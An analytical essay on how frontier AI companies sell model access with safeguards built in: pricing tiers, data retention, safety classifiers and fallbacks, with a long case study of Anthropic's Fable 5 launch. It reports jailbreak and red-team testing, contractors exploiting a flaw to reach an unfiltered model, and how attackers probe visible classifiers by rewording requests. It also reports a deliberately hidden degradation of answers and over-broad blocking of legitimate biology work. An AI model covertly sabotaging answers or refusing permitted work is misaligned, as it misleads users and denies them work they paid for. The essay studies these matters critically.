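# How AI companies build safety measures into the products they sell: pricing, data retention and access limits

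## What a customer buys from a frontier AI company

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Companies that build frontier models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok), mostly sell access to them rather than the models themselves. The model stays on servers that the company owns or rents, and the customer sends it text, images or files and receives an answer.

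Every request passes through machines the seller controls, so even after the customer has paid, the seller still decides which requests to answer, what to record, who may use a less restricted version, and how much anyone may use. Many of these decisions are safeguards, meaning measures a developer adds to prevent or detect harmful use or harmful behaviour of a model. They are also terms of sale, because they change what the customer gets for the money.

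### Ways of selling access

Individuals mostly buy a subscription or use a free plan. Lindy's *ChatGPT pricing*, a software vendor's guide to the 2026 plans, lists ChatGPT Go at $8 a month, Plus at $20 and Pro at $100, $200 or $500. The more expensive plans offer stronger models and larger allowances. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* page described unlimited use as "subject to abuse guardrails". Advertising is meant to help pay for the cheaper plans. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* announced tests of ads in the free and Go plans in the United States, while the higher plans would remain ad-free.

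Claude's plans show more clearly that a subscription buys a certain amount of use. In May 2026 Anthropic charged $20 a month for Claude Pro and reserved the right to change prices and plans at its discretion. It now sets the allowances of its other paid individual plans as multiples of Pro's. Max gives five times as much in every five-hour window and every week, and Ultra gives ten times as much a week. Access to Fable, the most capable line of Claude models on general sale, also depends on the plan. Free users do not get it, and Pro users pay for it with usage credits, which are bought in advance and cover use beyond the subscription, billed by consumption. Max and Ultra subscribers may spend up to half their weekly allowance on it.

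Business and enterprise plans add administrative controls and, more importantly, different data terms. Anthropic may train its models on individual subscribers' conversations unless they opt out, but by default it does not train on those of Team and Enterprise customers. Only its Enterprise customers can set their own retention periods, and OpenAI likewise lists custom retention policies as a feature of its Enterprise plan. Both companies therefore sell control over customers' records as part of their more expensive plans.

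Software developers usually buy through the API, the interface through which a customer's own software sends requests to a model. They pay by the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word. OpenAI sets separate rates for each model's input, output, and input that the system has already processed and stored, which is cheaper. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a request of 2,000 tokens with an answer of 500 costs 4.5 cents. The same exchange would cost a hundredth of that with the much smaller GPT-6 Luna.

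Customers can also buy the same models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services many firms already use. One attraction has been that a firm's data can stay with a supplier it already trusts. On Amazon Bedrock, the model marketplace of Amazon Web Services (AWS), customers' data stayed within AWS for every Claude model before Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

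The company that processes a customer's data depends on which service the customer uses, and product names are little help in identifying it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists Anthropic as the data processor on its own API, Microsoft Foundry, one of two Google Cloud services and Claude Platform on AWS. Amazon is the processor on Bedrock, which is also an AWS service. Responsibility for usage limits can be divided the same way. According to AWS's *Rate limits*, Anthropic handles the limits on Claude Platform on AWS.

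Customers who buy through a reseller are still subject to safety monitoring, though a different company may do it. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allows flagged traffic to be kept for up to 30 days. According to AWS, some model developers also require human review by Amazon staff as a condition of access to their models.

### The path of a request

A software company that builds a product on an API passes its users' questions to an AI company's model. Before it can send any, the AI company decides whether its account qualifies. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists what OpenAI may ask for before it opens certain models or features: business registration documents, a government-issued identity card and a selfie. OpenAI tells the customer the result but gives no further details, and it does not override decisions manually. A customer that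 fails keeps whatever access it already had.

Usage limits come next. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers of API customer, along with caps on requests and tokens per minute. New customers may start below the lowest tier until they build up a history, which Anthropic says is to guard against fraud and abuse. A customer who exceeds a per-minute cap gets an error and has to wait. One who reaches the monthly cap loses API access until the first of the next month, unless Anthropic agrees to raise the cap. This is the most open of the steps because customers can look up their limits, set lower ones for themselves and ask for higher ones.

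A request within the limits then goes to a safety classifier, a separate AI system that flags requests or answers that may be harmful. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers are versions of Claude that are prompted or specially trained for the task, and several can run at once, each detecting a particular kind of harm. On the Fable models, classifiers check files, web search results and stored memories as well as the user's latest message, so text the user never typed can trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

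The classifier mistakes that customers notice are false positives, in which a classifier flags a harmless request. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate work in cybersecurity, the life sciences and machine learning can trigger its classifiers, and calls the blocks on Fable "intentionally broad".

What happens after a classifier flags a request varies by company and product. On Claude, the request may end in a refusal or in a fallback, where a less capable model handles it instead. In the Claude apps, fallback is on by default, and the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Users can turn fallback off, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation, but the settings offer no way to turn off the classifier. For the API, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that developers have to opt in to fallback and can then accept the model Anthropic recommends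 or name up to three from a permitted list. A refusal usually includes a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", so the customer often learns roughly why the classifier intervened.

A customer may also pay for requests that the company refuses. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, including those flagged for biology, and says that charging for them disrupts large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It does this only in categories where it measures few false positives, which makes wrong charges less likely but doesn't help customers who are wrongly charged.

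OpenAI's published procedure puts more weight on repetition. Under its *Safety checks*, introduced with GPT-5, OpenAI sorts requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets errors and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days. Developers can attach a code called a "safety identifier" to each of their users so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the others. Without those codes, the whole organisation can temporarily lose access to certain models because of suspicious activity, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes flag legitimate security research, and takes appeals through its support staff.

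If nothing stops the request, the model answers it. The developer has shaped that answer through training, and the API customer shapes it further through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions given to the model before the conversation. Anthropic can also add text to the system prompt to steer the reply when a classifier flags a suspected attempt to produce spam or malware. Anthropic's description of this technique does not mention notifying the user. This makes it the hardest intervention for a customer to detect, because the answer still comes from the model the customer chose.

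Checks can continue until the full answer is delivered. A Claude classifier may stop an answer partway through. Anthropic then bills for the input and the part already delivered, but advises the developer to discard that part. OpenAI may hold an answer back until it completes a further check, so the user sees only a delay. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice of such a check does not in itself mean the company has found a violation.

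Finally, the provider records prompts, answers and classifier results in an abuse monitoring log, which it keeps for a set time to detect misuse. By default, OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days for most uses of its API, and for longer if the law requires it or if the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The reason to keep them is that some misuse is not visible in any single request. Anthropic, for instance, summarizes individual exchanges and then looks through the summaries for patterns across an account, such as an automated influence operation in which each message would look ordinary on its own.

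Some customers cannot accept such a record. The usual remedy is zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the provider does not keep prompts and answers after processing a request, apart from stated exceptions. At OpenAI, customers must go through the sales team, get prior approval and accept additional requirements before they can choose ZDR or a milder option called Modified Abuse Monitoring. Both keep the customer's content out of the abuse logs. ZDR also stops certain API functions from storing answers for later retrieval, a convenience for the customer that is unrelated to misuse.

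Zero data retention (ZDR) has important exceptions. According to *Our commitment to zero data retention*, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its scanner flags them as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material. OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR, with written notice to affected customers, and has begun to offer automated monitoring designed to work without the usual logs. Anthropic reviews ZDR requests one organisation at a time and requires limited retention for its "Covered Models", which are capable enough to carry special retention and access terms.

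Customers whose data is not retained can also face stricter checks on each request. A provider that cannot review the past month of traffic has more reason to decide whether to block a request when it arrives. In cybersecurity, OpenAI applies additional blocks to individual requests from zero data retention (ZDR) customers, on top of the account-level measures that apply to everyone.

### Why the seller can still change the product

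Whether the steps above are mandatory depends on who hosts the model. A model consists largely of its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, and some developers publish these weights for anyone to download. Anyone who runs a copy can decide whether to use a classifier or keep a log, and can retrain the model to remove refusals that the developer built in.

In June 2020, OpenAI launched an API for its GPT-3 models, forerunners of the ones behind ChatGPT, instead of releasing them as open source. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few besides big companies could have used them. And an API made it easier to respond to misuse, whereas with an open-source model "access cannot be adjusted" if it turns out to have harmful applications. At the time, OpenAI reviewed every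 application built on the API before it went live.

Toby Shevlane named the practice and set out a theory of it in *Structured Access* (2022). Structured access means a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, with two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop the user from altering or copying the system to get around the use controls. The use controls depend on this second set, which a developer gives up by releasing the model's weights.

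Shevlane's argument is based on the fact that software is both information and a tool. A company can withhold some kinds of information selectively, but anyone who knows enough to run a model for good purposes also knows enough to run it for bad ones. The company also cannot take information back or stop the recipient from passing it on. If it instead offers the model as a hosted service, it can limit what users do with the model and cancel their access. It can also vet users, offer them different tiers, cap their queries, watch for violations and withdraw a capability that proves dangerous.

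Shevlane also addressed the objection that this concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. Shevlane replied that open release lets people use a technology as they like but gives them no say over how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. The second reply depends on having a good outside body, because without one the company that judges the risk also collects the revenue.

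### Three motives for a restriction

Companies may restrict a hosted model to prevent harm, ration computing capacity, raise revenue or protect a market position, and they seldom separate these motives. Anthropic says its API limits are meant "to mitigate misuse and manage capacity". Its refusal categories also mix motives. Developers receive refusals in the same format whether a request could enable cyberattacks or could help develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict.

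Different motives produce different patterns of restriction. A restriction meant to prevent harm should depend on what the request contains and who is making it. Paying more should not be enough to lift it, but vetting might be, as in trusted access, where approved customers get a model with some safeguards removed. Rationing should affect harmless and harmful requests alike, be tightest where computing is scarcest, and ease as the company adds servers. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 500,000 input tokens a minute on the Fable 5 models and 2 million on the less capable Opus 5.5, which looks like rationing. A restriction meant to raise revenue should disappear at a higher price, and one meant to protect market position should fall on rivals or on customers who could become rivals.

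None of these signs is conclusive. A company short of capacity will often raise the price of its scarcest model, so a Claude Pro subscriber who must buy credits to use Fable can't tell whether the charge is meant to ration access or raise revenue. Query caps are even harder to interpret because they can serve both safety and commercial purposes. Shevlane recommended them as a defence against "model stealing", now usually called distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The copy may lack the original's safeguards, and it also competes with the original for customers.

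## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model sold with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, with safety classifiers that pass some requests to a less capable model. Claude Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of approved cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic charged the same for both, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and required that all traffic on both be retained for 30 days.

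Fable and Mythos cost the same, but customers had to pass vetting to get Mythos. This suggests that Anthropic restricted Fable to prevent harm. If it had mainly wanted to earn more from customers who needed the full model, it would probably have charged more for Mythos. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to build the safeguards, because they allowed it to sell the model widely. The previous model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, cost more than twice as much and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend or maintain critical software. When Anthropic started that programme in April, it said it hoped to offer such models to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough.

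### What the classifiers cover

Anthropic gave Fable 5 new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. In cybersecurity, they cover the writing of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. They also cover other stages of an attack, because the model can carry out several stages in sequence.

The largest change was in biology. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, and the company was no longer sure this was enough. Models had become better at real scientific work, and Anthropic worried that well-resourced groups might use one for dangerous research. In one test, it asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had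 not trained them for the task. Shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in such a virus, so this result alone is weak evidence that the models could help design a dangerous one. Anthropic still decided to divert most requests about biology and chemistry.

The distillation classifiers look for large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities.

When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, answered instead, and the user saw a notice of the switch. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out the next day that Fable also had separate limits on AI research, which users could not see.

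When the classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback because the classifier checks the original request again. On the API, Anthropic records in the response data which model answered, and the developer decides whether to tell the product's users.

### The safety margin

Anthropic set the classifiers to block more than they needed to. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why, placing requests on a line from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with "dual-use" requests, which could serve either purpose, in between. The classifiers block a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign but close to the dual-use ones. This makes them less likely to miss a harmful request that resembles a harmless one. At launch the margin was so wide that Fable diverted almost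 all questions about biology.

In biology, it is unusually hard to tell legitimate research from work intended to cause harm. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, worked with toxic components of snake venom. Someone planning harm can describe their work in the same terms.

Anthropic's main argument for the wide margin was that a more precise classifier needed further research, and waiting for it would have delayed Fable's general release by weeks or months. On this view, biologists lost little because they could still use Opus 4.8, and everyone else got a better model sooner. The argument is weaker for customers whose work mixes subjects, because a medical question in the middle of a long programming session can move the whole conversation to Opus.

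Anthropic also counts false positives more narrowly than its customers might. It treats a flag as an error only when the request falls outside what the classifier is supposed to block. The classifier is supposed to block dual-use research, so it is working as Anthropic intended when Fable hands over a vaccine researcher's harmless question about virology. A more accurate classifier would not help that researcher, who needs either a policy change or approval for a less restricted model.

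### The evidence at launch

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Customers can use this figure to estimate how often to expect a fallback, but it doesn't measure how many of the flagged requests were harmful. The rate can also vary widely between users. A programmer who never works on security may see no fallbacks, while a microbiologist may see them in most sessions.

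Anthropic tested whether people could get around the classifiers by running a bug bounty, which rewards outside testers for finding weaknesses. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, they found no universal jailbreak, which is one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Outside testing organisations had not found one on long tasks either, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic said it was probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

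The institute's partial success should probably count for more than the bug bounty. A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak is encouraging, but how much so depends on who the testers were and how they spent the time. If a specialist team made progress in a short test, a well-funded attacker with more time might get further. Anthropic cited such attackers as a reason for its broad biology safeguards.

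Anthropic's other tests were narrower:

- On a set of cyberattack tasks, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress, but nobody tried to evade them.
- An outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none of them.
- In an internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get Fable to complete a short offensive task, and could start again whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable resisted better than earlier Claude models on general sale. Most of these tasks were simple, and Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones.

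By 1 July, after these tests, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks one particular jailbreak in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2 of every 10,000 sessions are malicious, and that a classifier flags 99% of malicious sessions and 4.9% of harmless ones. For every 10,000 sessions, it will flag about 490 harmless ones and, on average, 1.98 malicious ones. It flags about 4.9% of all sessions, in line with Anthropic's figure of under 5%, but only about 0.4% of the flags are correct.

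A customer who gets one of these flags can reasonably assume that it is a mistake, but whether the classifier is too strict depends on how much harm it prevents and how much each false alarm costs. It flags about 250 harmless users for each malicious one. If a fallback costs a harmless user $5 in lost time and quality, catching one malicious session costs about $1,250. That is very cheap if the session might have helped someone start an epidemic, but expensive if it would only have produced malware that is already easy to find.

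Judging the safety margin, though, requires comparing the classifier with a narrower one. Suppose the narrower classifier flags 95% of malicious sessions and 0.7% of harmless ones. It would raise about 70 false alarms instead of 490, and catch 1.90 malicious sessions instead of 1.98. The margin therefore adds about 420 false alarms and catches 0.08 more malicious sessions, which is more than 5,000 false alarms for each additional malicious session caught. So even if a company is right to use a classifier, making it this broad may not be justified.

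The example doesn't account for repeated attempts by attackers, where a flag that fails to stop one session may still draw attention to the account. It also leaves out that a fallback inconveniences harmless users less than a refusal would, since they still get an answer from Opus.

The biggest unknown is how many sessions are really malicious. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a case of distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. The safeguards may have worked, few people may have tried to misuse the models, or Anthropic may have failed to notice misuse. The cases can't be used to estimate a rate, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and Fable was on sale for less than three months of that period.

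### What a fallback costs

*Claude Fable 5 costs $10/$50M tokens*, an online commentary, says customers paid Fable prices for answers from Opus after a fallback. Anthropic's own documents contradict this. At launch, Anthropic billed each attempt at the rates of the model that ran it. If the classifiers blocked an attempt before Fable had produced any output, Anthropic didn't charge for that attempt, and the customer paid only for the Opus answer.

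At Fable 5's prices, a session with one request of 100,000 input tokens and an answer of 2,000 costs $1.10. Opus 4.8 cost half as much, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so the customer pays 55 cents if the classifiers block Fable before it starts to answer. Under the commentary's account, the customer would pay $1.10. Requests with far more input than output are common when a model rereads a long conversation at every step. Upstash, a software company, measured 80,000 to 140,000 tokens per documentation query in its own tests, of which only 1,000 to 3,000 were output.

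If a Fable answer is blocked partway through, it can cost more than an uninterrupted one, because the customer pays for the retry at Opus's rates on top of Fable's charges.

Switching to Opus during a long conversation adds another cost. Each model has its own cache of processed input, so Opus has to store the conversation again, normally at 1.25 or 2 times the input price. After a fallback, Anthropic waives most of this cost and charges 10% of the input price (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). If Fable had already cached all 100,000 input tokens in the example, Opus would process them for 5 cents rather than at least 62.5 cents.

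Customers who use Anthropic's own fallback tools get this discount automatically. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, developers who write their own retry system have to claim it within five minutes, and batch requests do not qualify. AWS offers the same credit on Bedrock.

Anthropic later began charging for blocked requests in biology and certain other categories, as described in the previous section, and it justifies the charge with false positive rates as of September 2026. In the example, a biology flag could now add $1.00 for the blocked Fable input. If the Opus model that takes over costs the same as Opus 4.8, the customer would pay $1.55 for an Opus answer when a Fable answer would have cost $1.10. The commentary was wrong about how Anthropic calculates the bill, but a harmless biology question can now cost more if the classifier flags it.

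### Complaints and changes

Anthropic expected complaints. Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, said that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that it expected fewer harmless requests to fall back over time, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Users soon began posting examples of requests that had set off the filters. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a response to the launch in the AI newsletter Interconnects, called the cybersecurity and biology filters "quite sensitive" and potentially frustrating, but consistent with Anthropic's stated position.

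Biology researchers had the strongest grounds for complaint, because the classifiers blocked nearly all of their work from reaching the model they were paying for. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The classifiers also affected people outside research, such as patients who wanted help with lab results and students learning basic biology.

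On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's written rules, which it calls a constitution, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It asked internal and outside experts for comments and retrained the classifier on new data based on the revised rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to the newer Opus 5.

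The size of the fall suggests that the original margin was very wide. If biology fallbacks fell by 85%, about 17 of every 20 had involved requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable answer two months later. But Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applies the 85% only to benign questions about medicine and elementary biology, in which case fallbacks for biology as a whole fell by less. Anthropic said that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figure for how many harmful requests it misses. Outsiders can therefore see that the narrower margin helps customers, but can't tell whether it reduced protection.

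Cybersecurity customers got a similar change with Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September at the same base price, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. It also described this as a 60% cut in false positives, which is misleading because part of the fall came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. The classifier had been correct to block those requests under Anthropic's earlier rules. Fable 5.1 still hands off requests for exploit development and penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

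Because Fable and Mythos share a model, comparing their scores gives a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, and Opus 5 scored 52.3%. If the difference between Fable and Mythos is not due to chance, the safeguards removed more than half of the model's advantage over Opus on that test. The loss seems to depend on the task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific research, a gap well within the margin of error that Anthropic had reported for the same test in September.

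Anthropic tightened its safeguards against distillation over the same period. Fable 5.1 restricts how new API accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation, and Anthropic expects to break a small number of customers' custom integrations when it extends the restriction to all accounts. Anthropic says requests that try to extract the model's reasoning now get no fallback.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic again priced it the same as Mythos, but cut the input price to $8 and the output price to $40, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic still sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, even though it now recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. Opus 5.5 has its own classifiers and falls back to the same two models. If Anthropic keeps using those two models as the fallback while Fable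 improves, users will see a larger drop in capability with each false positive, even if false positives become rarer.

### 133 million exchanges without the biology classifiers

For most of the year before Fable's launch, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's human feedback platforms operated without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Contractors use these platforms to converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August.

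The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and also the logging of flagged exchanges, so Anthropic had no record that would have revealed the problem. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of these vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

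This is fairly reassuring, but it relies heavily on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts, since staff read only 92 of them. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concluded that similar undiscovered problems were now more likely, and raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

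In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip of another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, their access included Mythos Preview with no blocking by biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it.

Both failures happened before Fable 5 went on sale, so they aren't evidence about how accurate its classifiers are. But they weaken the case for accepting so many false positives in the public product, because a broad classifier gives less protection if an attacker can reach a similar model another way. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have done so by getting a job with one of its vendors.

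## Hidden limits on AI research requests in Fable 5

Fable 5 also went on sale with a safeguard that customers could not see. It applied to "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most capable large language models (LLMs), the type of AI model behind Claude and ChatGPT. When Anthropic's systems detected a request for help with this work, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answer less useful. Anthropic would not notify the user or switch the request to another model.

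Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. Willison quoted the passage at length. It gave three examples of the work it covered: the systems that carry out a new model's first and largest round of training, the infrastructure that spreads training over many computers, and the design of chips for machine learning. It also named three methods for weakening an answer:

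- Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding instructions that the user can't see.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that the company adds to a model's internal calculations while it runs, to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is a light form of retraining that changes or adds only a small share of a model's parameters.

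Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, as revised on 11 June, reports that early prototypes of the limits made the model less forthcoming and also caused repeated reasoning failures, which the company treated as possible signs of distress in the model. It found no increase in those signs in the version it launched. A customer who ran into failures like these would have had no reason to suspect that a safeguard caused them.

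Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those few customers could be heavily affected. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent as much traffic as an average customer, the limit would weaken the responses to 30% of their requests. If each sent ten times the average, the share would be 3%. AI research groups are probably heavy users, so 3% may be closer to the true share, but they would not know which responses had been weakened.

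### From launch to apology

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and criticism of the hidden limit began within hours (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Late on Wednesday evening, Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible (Understanding AI, *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*). It apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". On Thursday it revised the system card. From that week, flagged AI research requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and API customers would get a reason for each refusal.

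Anthropic kept the restriction itself and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers. The revised description of the safeguard includes no estimate of how much traffic it affects, so the 0.03% figure applies only to the version Anthropic withdrew.

### Why Anthropic hid the limit

Anthropic limited this work because Claude might help other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, though the company said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected some developers to ignore them and wanted a technical barrier to stop those most willing to break the rules.

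After the backlash, a spokesperson added a national security reason. The United States and its allies have an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries optimise their own chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The revised system card does not mention this reason in its section on the safeguard.

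Anthropic said that hiding the limit had allowed it to target the limit more narrowly and launch Fable quickly "with very few false positives". When a safeguard is visible, an attacker who sees a request fall back can reword it and learn from each attempt what triggers the classifier. To withstand that, the classifier has to cover many variations of a forbidden request, which takes time to get right and catches more harmless requests. If users can't tell when a safeguard has triggered, they have less to learn from.

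Secrecy would probably have worked worst against the developers Anthropic was most worried about, which weakens this otherwise reasonable argument. Anthropic had disclosed in the system card that the limit existed and roughly what it covered. A large AI company could have tested Fable on engineering problems with known solutions and compared its answers with those of other models to find where it did unexpectedly badly. A university group or a start-up would have had less time and money for such tests.

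Secrecy also makes false positives harder to correct, because users can't report a mistake if they don't know that a safeguard has triggered. A low complaint rate would therefore have been poor evidence that the hidden limit was accurate. By contrast, users could see the biology classifier's fallbacks, and their complaints gave Anthropic examples of the classifier's errors.

### Whether customers could rely on the answers

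Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. This is especially serious in research, where people use failures as evidence. Suppose a team asks Fable to implement a new training method, and the resulting model performs badly. The method may be bad, Fable may have made an ordinary mistake, or Anthropic may have weakened the code. A team that can't rule out the third explanation may abandon a good idea or spend weeks looking for a bug. It would presumably also pay Fable's full price for the weakened answer, because Fable had produced it.

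Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models who writes Interconnects, called a model that secretly becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned". Anthropic might reply that a model is misaligned when it acts against its developer's intentions, and that Anthropic had chosen this behaviour. But the system card listed, among the risks of releasing Fable, that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers. Under the hidden limit, Anthropic would have deliberately given some of those developers worse help, and they would have been no better able to detect it than if the model were misaligned.

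Visible fallback mostly resolves this objection. Researchers now know when Opus has answered, and can discard the result, rewrite the code themselves or use another company's model. Understanding AI also reported a worry about academics who want to measure what Fable can do, and visible fallback only partly helps them. They no longer risk unknowingly publishing a misleadingly low score, but they still can't test the full model on the restricted tasks.

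The change did less to restore trust. Lambert had asked at launch why Anthropic didn't use a classifier for AI research as it did in other areas. When Anthropic adopted one, he welcomed it but wrote that it did "not fully address the trust that has been broken". Customers have to take Anthropic's word that it has no other hidden limits, and some were already suspicious. According to Goldman, developers had complained earlier in 2026 that unannounced changes to Claude Code made it worse. In its apology, Anthropic said users should be able to see which safeguards are in place and why, but the change covered only AI development. It did not cover the instructions Anthropic can add to the system prompt when it suspects spam or malware.

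### Whether the limit protects Anthropic's market position

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". A notice does not address this criticism, since a rival who is told about a restriction is still restricted. Willison (2026) welcomed the notice but thought Anthropic should drop the whole category.

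The restriction does resemble one meant to protect a market position in several ways. It falls on companies that compete with Anthropic or might, and Anthropic's description makes no exception for a rival with better safeguards than its own. There also seems to be no way to earn an exemption. In its announcement of Fable 5.2, Anthropic invites organisations working in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos but names no equivalent programme for AI research. If the worry is that some AI developers have weak safeguards, Anthropic could in principle vet them too.

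Still, these features don't prove that the safety reason was a pretext. Anthropic believes the danger comes from other companies building powerful models, so a sincere attempt to reduce it would affect the same companies as an attempt to suppress competition. Shortly before the launch, Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, which gave it a strong financial interest in keeping its lead. That interest makes its motives harder to judge from outside and would make independent vetting more valuable.

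The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's motives were probably mixed and that this was acceptable. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he argued that the company had legitimate reasons not to want others to build frontier models with Fable, even if some of those reasons were competitive, but he called the secrecy a serious mistake. Most companies have no general duty to help their competitors, so the objection is stronger when the customer isn't one. Anthropic's terms prohibit building competing models, but its classifiers screen for technical subjects such as distributed training, which academics also study. Anthropic says the classifiers are narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

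### Whether Anthropic should keep the full model for itself

Jeremy Howard, who leads the nonprofit research group fast.ai, argued that the restriction was dangerous even by Anthropic's own standards. In his view, Anthropic could still use its best model to build a better one while hindering everyone else who tried, so the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic's power over other developers would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these abilities would slow scientific progress.

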